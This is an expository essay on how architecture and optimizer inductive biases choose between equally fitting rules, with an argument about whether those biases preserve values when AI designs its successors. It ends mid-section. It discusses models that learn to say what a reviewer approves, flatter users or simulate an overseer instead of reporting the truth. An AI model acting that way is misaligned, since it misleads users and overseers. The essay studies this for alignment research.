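# Architecture and optimizer biases as an anchor for values when AI designs its successors

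## Why architecture and optimizer matter to what a successor learns

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs it, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine how to act in other cases. A neural network's bias comes partly from its architecture (its fixed structure) and partly from its optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the network). Until now people have chosen both, and the leading language models have very similar architectures. AI systems that design other AI systems could change that. A successor, an AI system largely designed or trained by an earlier one, might receive the same training data about honesty or harm as its predecessor but learn different rules from it because its inductive bias is different. How serious that danger is depends on how much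 of a system's values comes from the training data and how much from the inductive bias.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. It takes in text coded as numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training usually starts from random weights. Training then adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures in a single number how far the outputs are from the wanted ones.

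Gradient descent does this in small steps. For each weight it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way downhill, and the process repeats with a new batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − η · P · gradient

Here η is the step size and P is a matrix that rescales the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves P out, while Adam, a widely used optimizer, gives every weight its own scale. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, stress that the rule is local, meaning it uses only the slope at the current weights. A neural network's loss has many low points, unlike a single bowl, where every route would end at the same bottom and the route would affect only the speed. The route therefore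 affects which low point training reaches, and two runs can end with equal loss but quite different networks.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is a stack of layers with two parts each. In the attention part, each position in the text takes in information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the learned weights. The second part processes each position separately. It multiplies by weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) and multiplies by weights again. Without the activation function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one. Designers choose the number of layers, the form of the attention and the activation function. Ordinary training changes only the weights.

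### Two rules that pass the same training

Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, and a reviewer scores the answers. The developers hope the model will learn the rule "tell the truth", but it could instead learn "say what the reviewer approves". If the reviewer judges every training case correctly, both rules give the same answers and get the same loss. They give different answers only later, on a question that the reviewer would get wrong.

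*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show, and a second part answers questions about what is happening. The second part could be a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor has inferred, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and doctors the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Training contains only cases that people can judge with confidence, and the two have identical loss on those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

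In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday version, in which a model learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if all the verdicts are right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and the difference shows only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch. The paper proves that if the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that stays optimal under all changes of circumstance simulates the engineer. It also proves that if the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method may still produce the simulator, provided that the method doesn't favor any of the agents capable enough to do well in training over the others.

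The second result shows only a possibility, without giving its probability, and it depends heavily on the proviso. Gradient descent on a transformer reaches some solutions far more readily than others that score just as well, so real training is not indifferent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point that two settings of the weights can both do well in training but differ on new inputs, and that which of them training finds depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

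Sycophancy, or agreement with users against the evidence, often grows after training on human preferences, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of excessive flattery. These are poor examples of a tie between two rules, because human raters often prefer agreeable answers, so the feedback itself favoured approval over truth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data, and better data might therefore correct it. More accurate labels would not help the code-labelling model, whose labels were already perfect.

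### What breaks the tie

Linear regression is simple enough to show the separate effects of architecture and optimizer, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses it for that purpose. A version with two weights is enough for the choice between truth and approval. Let T be 1 if a statement is true and A be 1 if the reviewer approves it, and let both be 0 otherwise. The model gives each statement the score

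score = 2·a·A + t·T

where a and t are the weights. The factor 2 belongs to the architecture: the approval signal simply arrives at double strength. In training T and A always agree, and the wanted score is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Any pair of weights with 2a + t = 1 then fits perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs. The table shows where training ends in four cases, all with zero training loss.

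| Learner | a | t | Score for a falsehood the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, approval signal doubled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent from zero, truth signal doubled instead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adam from zero, approval signal doubled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent from a = 0, t = 1, approval signal doubled | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training data is the same in every row. Gradient descent changes the weight on the stronger signal twice as fast, so that signal ends up accounting for most of the model's output. Adam makes the step sizes more equal, which weakens this effect. In the last row, the starting weights already fit the data, so training doesn't change them.

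*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining a class of functions and the optimizer as selecting one from that class. This is a useful starting point, but it leaves out that some functions in the class are easier to reach than others. The table shows that doubling either signal changes which functions are easy to reach, even though the class stays exactly the same.

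A small change to the architecture can also alter what a real transformer learns easily. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned the activation functions of small transformers to one kind of data, froze them, and trained new models with them on other kinds. The tuned functions amount to 128 numbers. Across more than 6,000 models, functions tuned on ordinary language also helped with code, while those tuned on mathematics made models worse than the standard transformer at both language and code. Part of the effect is present before any learning. When every layer except the embeddings (the first and last) was frozen at random values, the tuned networks reached 39.5% accuracy on a mathematics test, against 22.3% for the standard ones. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, and the study measured prediction and accuracy,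 so it is not direct evidence about values.

Chance also affects what a successor learns. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a language model to check sums under a reward that partly favoured agreement with the user. Each prompt carried a label describing how suggestible the evaluator was. They hoped that a "not suggestible" label would later bring out honest answers. Nine runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Six learned to follow the label, and three stayed sycophantic.

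Training data and reward are also usually listed as sources of bias. Within one stage of training, they determine which rules fit equally well. They also influence later stages, because what a network has already learned affects how it learns from new training. In a roundup of research on SGD, Quintin Pope suspects that many of the biases of both people and AI systems come from architecture, training process and data acting together. If he is right, a new architecture trained on the same human text might keep more of the old biases than its design alone would suggest.

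### The anchor argument

An anchor here is something that stays fixed across generations of AI systems and so limits how far their values drift. Inductive biases from the architecture and optimizer could serve as an anchor.

1. Lessons underdetermine values: the examples and rewards in training fit more than one set of values.
2. Inductive biases fill the gap.
3. Today's biases, those of gradient descent on transformers, fill it roughly as people would.
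4. The biases stay the same from one generation of AI systems to the next.
5. So the values that people teach survive succession.

The claim that lessons underdetermine values needs little evidence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, so any prediction about new cases rests on an assumption. The size of the gap between lessons and values in practice is an empirical question. The gap may well widen, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, systems that learn from fewer examples meet more situations unlike any in their training. Biases fill the gap more or less by definition, if luck counts as a bias. The third and fourth premises are empirical, and the argument depends on them. It also depends on an unstated premise, that each generation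 passes the lessons on intact.

For the third premise, the hopeful view starts from the finding that gradient descent tends to learn simple functions first, though studies measure simplicity in different ways. If "be honest" is simpler than "be honest except where the reviewer would not notice", a model might learn the honest rule despite small errors in the feedback. Harris and colleagues describe this hope and cite supporting experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' faulty labels corrected some of the errors. They also give the counterargument that "agree with the user" is simple too and lowers the loss a great deal.

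Pope came away from his reading more inclined to think that people and AI systems share biases. Brains, like SGD, probably learn by noisy and less than optimal steps. He also concedes how far this is from values, since the available mathematics can rank functions by how wiggly they are and has no comparable way to rank them by their bearing on deception. And models do sometimes settle on rules that no person would. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues, each about an expression with two unknowns, and then asked for the value of an expression with none. Before answering, the model asked "What's 6?" (The lessons here were in the prompt and changed no weights, so the case bears on the biases of the finished model.)

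Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith called this plausible but unproven, partly because training on human writing makes human concepts available as motives. He added that an AI system can be strange on some out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike its training data, without being strange on the ones that matter or in a catastrophic way. His point makes the word "roughly" in the third premise easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

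Recent practice gives the fourth premise some support. Teney and colleagues note that leading language models share similar architectures and that common variations have little effect on overall performance. But their own experiments weaken this support, because they show that a change can leave general performance the same and still alter what is easy to learn in one domain. Automated systems that search for better designs would make many such changes. The premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs, since a new learner with quite different biases would do no harm if it filled the gaps about values in the same way. And if the third premise is false, stable biases would pass on the same misreading each time.

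Human upbringing is the familiar case in which all this seems to work. A child today is born with much the same kind of brain as its grandparents. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on brain-like AI, describes that inheritance as learning algorithms together with a reward function that shapes desires. Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases* lists a small research agenda whose roughly four full-time researchers hope to find out how people learn trust and honesty and to apply the method to AI. A parent who says "don't hit your brother" does not have to add that sisters count too, because the child will mostly understand what the parent meant. Some children learn "don't get caught" instead, which is a form of the approval rule, but parents know to look out for it because they once learned in the same way. An AI system that redesigns the learner removes this similarity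 between teacher and learner. Even if it repeated to its successor every lesson it had received, word for word, its own experience of learning them would be a poor guide to what the successor learned.

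## How a network's architecture favours simple functions

An architecture has a bias even before training begins. A network with random weights already computes a function, since it maps every input to an output. Different random weights may give a different function or the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Some functions correspond to vastly more weight settings than others, so they fill more of the space that gradient descent searches.

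### Counting the functions of seven inputs

To make counting functions practical, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. Seven inputs allow 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such lists. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and roughly 2,000 weights, and could express almost all of these functions. Its activation function was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers sampled up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

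Some functions came up repeatedly in 10^10 draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10^18. The frequencies fit a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7·r). By that law, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

The common functions were also the simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's list of outputs. A list of 128 zeros has a very short program, while a list with no pattern has none much shorter than the list itself. A result from algorithmic information theory then limits how often random weights can produce f:

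P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the map, not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of description halves the ceiling, so ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold. The result holds only for maps that are simple and send many settings to the same function. It shows that any bias will take this form, but not that any particular map is biased. The evidence that real networks have the bias comes from counting.

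No program can compute K for every list, so in practice the formula uses a computable substitute for K(f). The main one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts new patterns as it goes through the list, much as file compression does. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. For images they used the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a small change would alter the network's answer. None of these measures gives the complexity of a value such as "tell the truth". They correlate but pick up different regularities, and the paper leaves open which of them best captures those of the real world.

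### From random weights to trained ones

Suppose that training worked by pure luck: draw random weights, check them against the training set S, and repeat until a setting fits. The chance of ending with a function f that fits would be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. In Bayesian terms P(f) is the prior and P(f | S) the posterior. For a choice such as the one between telling the truth and saying what the reviewer approves, this has an awkward consequence. Both rules fit the data, so dividing by P(S) leaves their ratio alone. If random weights produced the approval rule three times as often as the truth rule, the odds would still be three to one after a million examples on which the two agree.

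Real training follows gradients, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how much difference that makes in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits in 10,000 images, stopped once it classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 further images. They repeated this a million times from new random weights. Each possible set of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were about 10^30 possible functions. For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, based on networks with infinitely wide layers.

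The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws, and a few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. The agreement also held, though somewhat less closely, for Adam and other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM on film reviews. (An LSTM is an older, recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory.) Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias and that most of the bias is present before training.

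This is encouraging for the anchor argument, since it would mean that changing the optimizer matters less than changing the architecture. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment didn't test out-of-distribution inputs, and none of the networks was a transformer. The result may also not carry over to value training, because developers usually train values into a language model whose weights already come from earlier training, and Quintin Pope describes experiments in which a network's inductive biases adapt to the training labels as it learns.

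### How strong the bias has to be

Early experimenters couldn't weaken the bias to see whether generalization suffered. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, made this possible by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and drawing the starting weights from bell curves of different widths, from 1 to 8. Wider curves weaken the bias towards functions of low Lempel-Ziv complexity with tanh, but make hardly any difference with the ReLU.

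They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the networks with width 1 made far fewer errors than those with width 8. On very complex targets, both did badly.

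The networks with width 8 were still strongly biased towards simplicity, producing the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function, but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the networks with width 1, each extra bit also halves the probability of any one function, so the two effects cancel and random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. If the bias is slightly weaker, so that a function with K bits of complexity has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), functions with 100 more bits are together 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as the simpler ones. SGD could not make up for the weaker bias.

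So a modest change to a design can ruin generalization even though the network still favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on two standard image collections, where test error rose with the width of the starting weights and with the number of layers. The bias toward simplicity can also be too strong. At width 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, and training might similarly drop some of the justified exceptions to a moral rule that has many.

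### What is simple for a transformer

Work on transformers mostly uses a different measure, sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an n-bit input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Averaging this over all inputs and dividing by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

Parity depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even, so every flip changes the output and the sensitivity is 1. Majority depends on whether there are more ones than zeros. With seven bits, a flip can change the output only if the input has three or four ones. There are 70 such inputs, and for each of them four of the seven possible flips change the output. The average over all 128 inputs is 70 × 4 / 128, or about 2.19 flips, and dividing by seven gives a sensitivity of 0.31. With 101 bits, majority's sensitivity falls to about 0.08.

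| Function of seven bits | Sensitivity | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | Short |
| Majority | 0.31 | Short |
| A typical random function | About 0.5 | About as long as the list of outputs |
| Parity | 1 | Short |

Parity is thus simple by Kolmogorov's measure and as complex as possible by sensitivity.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. When they drew the weights uniformly from a wide range, random transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and random LSTMs did so much less often. With the starting weights that practitioners normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks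 made no errors. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the networks' outputs on other strings came from their biases. The transformers learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

A third experiment is closer to the problem of faulty human feedback. The correct answer depended on only a few of the bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. Transformers learned the correct rule almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the errors and generalized poorly. A reviewer's occasional mistakes might therefore have little effect on a transformer. A reviewer with a consistent blind spot is a harder case, because those mistakes, like the engineer's, follow a learnable pattern. Errors in the inputs, such as a transcript that misreports what happened, are a separate problem. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that LSTMs generally fail to learn from noisy inputs, that transformers succeed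 on some functions and fail on others, and that the bias towards low sensitivity causes the failures.

Theory explains some of this. If an attention layer averages n bits equally, flipping one bit moves the average by only 1/n. The flip rarely changes the majority but always changes the parity, so to compute parity the later layers have to turn an ever smaller difference into an opposite output as n grows. Attention can also be uneven, so a proof has to cover more than plain averages. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves bounds on how much single input bits can influence the attention weights. Hahn had earlier proved limits on what transformers can express, including limits on parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues recount that a transformer can represent parity for inputs up to a fixed length, but in experiments it struggles to learn a version that generalizes.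 The proofs concern what is possible or hard for the architecture, while the evidence that trained transformers lean towards low sensitivity in general comes from measurements on small models.

### Simple in which language?

Even the length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, a basic result about Kolmogorov complexity, limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

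K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof is to put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for x. This gives a U program that prints x, and c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. For very long strings the constant hardly matters, which is why people often speak of Kolmogorov complexity as if it were objective.

When two rules are both short, c can be large enough to determine which one counts as simpler. Suppose that in one language the truth rule takes 40 bits and the approval rule takes 50. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, the theorem allows a second language in which the order is reversed. With a = 1, a ten-bit difference changes the bound by a factor of about a thousand. An architecture is loosely like a language, because it makes some functions easier to express in weights than others. But the theorem covers only general-purpose languages,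 and a network of fixed size isn't one, so not even a constant like c limits how much a function's simplicity can differ between two architectures.

Different architectures favour different functions. A recurrent network can compute parity with a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one, while transformers struggle with this task. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) introduces a task on which transformers do better. The network sees a series of random vectors, followed by a query that correlates with one of them, and must output a transformed copy of the vector that comes after the match. Similarly, a reader who meets "Inspector Varga" early in a novel can later complete "Inspector" with "Varga". Transformers got as close to a perfect score as the noise in the task allows. Recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer family that also carries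 a running memory) did substantially worse with about the same number of weights and amount of computation.

Smaller design choices, such as the activation function and the scale of the weights, also alter a network's bias. Teney and colleagues examined these effects in *Neural Redshift*, before their work on tuned activation functions described in the previous section. Pope was surprised to read that changing the activation function can remove the usual preference for slowly varying functions and leave networks that work as well or better on some tasks.

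Pope also discusses a case in which the networks' kind of simplicity differs from Kolmogorov's. The training data had one very simple feature that classified most examples correctly and a slightly more complex one that classified them all. The networks learned the simple feature and memorized the exceptions. A short program would have used the second feature, since listing the exceptions would make it longer. Pope checked whether more training would make the networks switch, and after 2.5 million steps they had not. In the reviewer example, the equivalent would be a model that learns "agree" as its rule and memorizes the cases in which agreement lowered its reward, so that it would pass every training question but still flatter people on new ones.

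### Moving one component

Work on grokking gives the clearest example of a small change in architecture affecting how a network learns. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, sometimes after thousands more passes through the data, begins to get new cases right. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They varied only the position of layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed average and spread. According to the paper, this position affects how a transformer learns but not what it can express.

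Normalizing only the inputs to the second part of the layer, which processes each position separately, led to the fastest generalization. Normalizing the inputs to attention as well was slower, normalizing only the attention inputs was slower still, and using no normalization was slowest. Without normalization, the network could use the size of its internal numbers as a shortcut for memorizing. Attention compares positions using "queries" and "keys", then passes on "values". The network grokked much sooner when Singh and colleagues normalized only the values, but it had not generalized after 10,000 passes when they normalized only the queries and keys.

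The four main variants all ended with the same kind of solution, built on periodic waves, but the bias affected when they reached it. The timing matters because a developer with a limited budget may stop when the training loss is near zero, at which point one variant has learned addition and another has memorized a table of answers. The developer could not tell the two apart from the training curve, because Singh and colleagues also found that how quickly a variant fits its training data does not predict how soon it generalizes. Nobody has run the same comparison on models learning a value instead of addition.

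### Architecture or gradient descent?

Researchers disagree about how much of networks' ability to generalize comes from the architecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues think most of it does. They point out that networks trained with methods other than SGD, including some that use no gradients, also generalize well, and that the noise in SGD typically improves results by at most a few percent over plain gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues went further in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They found networks that fit the data well without using gradients in the search, and argued that the implicit bias of gradient descent isn't needed to explain generalization.

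The best reply so far concerns what training does to the initial bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier from starting weights of 25 different scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, every network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on its training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes did not close the gap. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, which rescale their steps, the range shrank to between four and five percentage points. With a high learning rate, momentum and a penalty on large weights, SGD reduced the range to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy on new images.

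These results conflict with the Bayesian picture less than they seem to. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and kept the architecture's other features fixed. Good training therefore erased the effect of a poor starting scale, and the networks that lost this effect generalized best. An architectural preference for simple functions could well have survived. Mingard and colleagues also claim only that the prior explains why large networks generalize at all. They treat what makes one working network better than another as a separate question, and allow that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

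For a successor's values, the second question may matter more. Any successor worth worrying about will generalize well on ordinary inputs, and both the truth rule and the approval rule do that. Which one a successor learns could depend on differences far too small to show up in an average over 100 test images. At that scale, the evidence gives no reason to think that the architecture alone determines the rule, and a designer who kept the architecture and changed only the training recipe could still get a different one.

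## How the optimizer changes which solution is learned

Because a neural network's loss has many low points, two optimizers can train the same architecture to the same loss and still produce different networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v, doubles its input whenever uv = 2. The solutions lie in two separate valleys of the loss. The settings u = 1, v = 2 and u = −1, v = −2 both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at u = v = 0, the network outputs zero and the loss is high. An optimizer that moves downhill from somewhere near zero ends in one valley or the other, depending on where it starts and how it sizes its steps. Both valleys hold the same function in this example, but in a large network, the functions in different valleys agree on the training data and can disagree elsewhere.

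### Functions a network can express and functions it can reach

Theorists often compare architectures by the functions they could compute with some setting of the weights. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this is an incomplete guide, because training reaches only some of those functions and the optimizer helps determine which. Their example is the recurrent network. Theorists have known since the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning that with the right weights they could carry out any computation a computer can. But gradient descent trains them by passing an error signal back through every step of the input, and the signal often fades to almost nothing on the way. If the route to a function crosses a region where the signal vanishes, training may never reach that function, and the recurrent networks that gradient descent can reach may not be Turing complete.

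Designers can therefore use the optimizer to introduce a bias deliberately. Pascanu and colleagues illustrate this with forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on a new task. Unlike Adam, the optimizer Shampoo estimates how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another, which should help it avoid unnecessary weight changes and disturb less of the network. They trained a small network on three versions of handwritten-digit recognition in turn, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They tuned each optimizer separately and used the same starting weights for all of them. After the final task, the Shampoo network performed best across the three tasks, and its internal representation took up fewer dimensions than those of the networks trained with SGD and AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

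In another test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. It kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, but with Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. Language models are also trained in stages, so the optimizer could affect how much early training on honesty survives later training on programming, though this is a long way to extrapolate from digits.

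Their other example is sparsity, meaning that few weights matter. If the optimizer multiplies each weight's step by the weight's size, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same slope. Small weights get stuck near zero, training relies on the large ones, and an engineer can then delete most of the network with little harm. An earlier method, Power-propagation, achieved this by rewriting every weight as a power of another number, and Pascanu and colleagues point out that changing the optimizer gives the same dynamics. Training becomes slower and harder to tune, but a designer might accept that to get a particular kind of solution.

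One objection is that designers could fix the optimizer and put every bias into the architecture, since rewriting the weights can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues don't dispute the equivalence, but they reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimizer. They add that people who fine-tune a large pretrained model can no longer change its architecture but can still change how they train it. Developers are usually in this situation when they train values.

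They also answer the objection that hand-made biases are a mistake and that systems should discover everything from data. They argue that today's systems already have biases from their designers' choices, whether or not anyone has noticed them, so it is better to understand them. They suggest that some human habits of thought come from biases of this kind, such as breaking problems into subgoals because memory and time are limited. The Go program AlphaGo had no such limits, and its move 37 against Lee Sedol looked alien, perhaps because it served no subgoal that a person would recognize. Training that only minimizes a fixed loss does little to encourage human-style subgoals, so designers who want them may have to build in the bias.

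### Learning one component at a time

The clearest account of how an optimizer selects a solution comes from studying a two-layer network with no activation function. Its output is V·U·x, where x is the input and U and V are weight matrices. The network can express only linear functions, but its loss is non-convex because the two weight matrices are multiplied together. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) build on earlier proofs and use this network to compare gradient descent with a newer optimizer.

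What the network has to learn splits into components. Each one links an input pattern to an output pattern with some strength s, which measures how strongly the first predicts the second in the training data. In a network that learns the properties of animals, a strong component might separate birds from fish, and a weak one robins from sparrows. The analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal scale and tiny starting weights that line up with the components, so that each component develops independently. Let u and v now be one component's weights in the two layers, and let σ = uv be the strength learned so far. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

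du/dt = v(s − σ)

dv/dt = u(s − σ)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so growth is very slow while both are tiny. If they start equal, the two equations combine into

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

A population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room follows the same equation. The early growth rate is 2s, so the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at σ = 0.001, the strong one is 99% complete at time 1.6, when the weak one has reached only 2.4% of its final strength. The weak one takes until time 5.8 to get that far. In between, the network passes close to a saddle point, where the slope is zero although a way down exists, and the loss hardly changes for a while. The network thus learns a simpler solution before a more complex one, where "simpler" means lower rank, or fewer components in use. Researchers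 who study the bias of random weights measure simplicity differently, by short programs and low sensitivity.

### Muon's update rule

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. It works on whole matrices of weights and removes the differences in strength that put the components in order. For a weight matrix W, one step is

M = μ · (previous M) + gradient

M = A·S·Bᵀ

new W = old W − η·A·Bᵀ

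The first line computes the momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients; μ sets how much. The second line is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and puts their strengths in S. The last line leaves S out, so every component of the update gets strength 1. If the gradient has one component of strength 4 and another of strength 0.1, both move the weights equally far. An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of a polynomial formula, the Newton–Schulz iteration.

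Theorists mostly study a simplified Muon, spectral descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no momentum. In the two-layer network it makes u and v grow at a constant rate until the component is complete. Starting from almost zero, u = v = t, and so

σ(t) = min(t², s)

All the components grow together. Each one finishes at time √s, so the weak component is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 2.

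| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral descent, s = 4 | Spectral descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

Step sizes mean different things in the two optimizers, so we can compare only the order of events, not their timing. Both optimizers end at the same function here because this network has only one solution. In networks with several solutions, the order matters because what a network learns early affects which solution it finds later.

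Muon spread because it trains models quickly. It did well in a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, and some large models now use it. Dragutinović and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat, Andrej Karpathy's small open chat model, as models trained with Muon. They also cite a report on GLM-5, whose developers found it better to apply Muon to each attention head separately. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) cites four more papers from 2025 and 2026 for Muon's wide use in training large language models. We can only speculate about companies that keep their training recipes secret. The fourth premise of the anchor argument, that biases stay the same from one generation of AI systems to the next, needs a qualification, because some leading developers changed the optimizer within two years of Muon's release for reasons that had nothing to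 do with bias.

### A digit, a pixel and a missing skip

Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for tasks in which the order of learning affects the result. In the first task, each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position depended on the digit. A network could label every training image correctly by either reading the digit or locating the pixel. The pixel was a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. To see which cue a network relied on, the researchers showed it images in which the two conflicted, such as a 7 with the pixel in the position for a 6.

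The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer, and at the end it still followed the digit more often than the pixel. The network trained with Muon ended up following the pixel more often, although the training data was identical. Both networks had learned both cues, since a simple classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer, but they differed in which cue usually decided the answer. A language model might similarly represent both what is true and what the reviewer would approve, and still base its answer on what the reviewer would approve.

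Which optimizer did better depended on the brightness of the pixel. When the pixel was dim, the digit was the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, and SGD networks did better than Muon networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, the order reversed and SGD did worse. Adam could also do worse than SGD. This result corrects earlier papers, which argued that SGD's simplicity bias is a handicap when spurious features are present. It is not a reason to prefer SGD in general, because a bias towards strong signals favours the approval rule whenever approval is the stronger signal, as in the earlier two-weight model.

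The comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because it used each network from the point in training when it did best on digit-only images, and finding that point requires images without the misleading cue. A developer with plenty of cases that separate truth from approval could add them to the training data and wouldn't have to rely on the optimizer.

The second task tested whether a network finds one rule that works in many situations. It used seven input formats and seven output channels, which could stand for text, pictures, sound and so on. The network always had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to the same four patterns. Each format encoded the numbers differently and had its own layer leading into a large, shared middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of format and channel.

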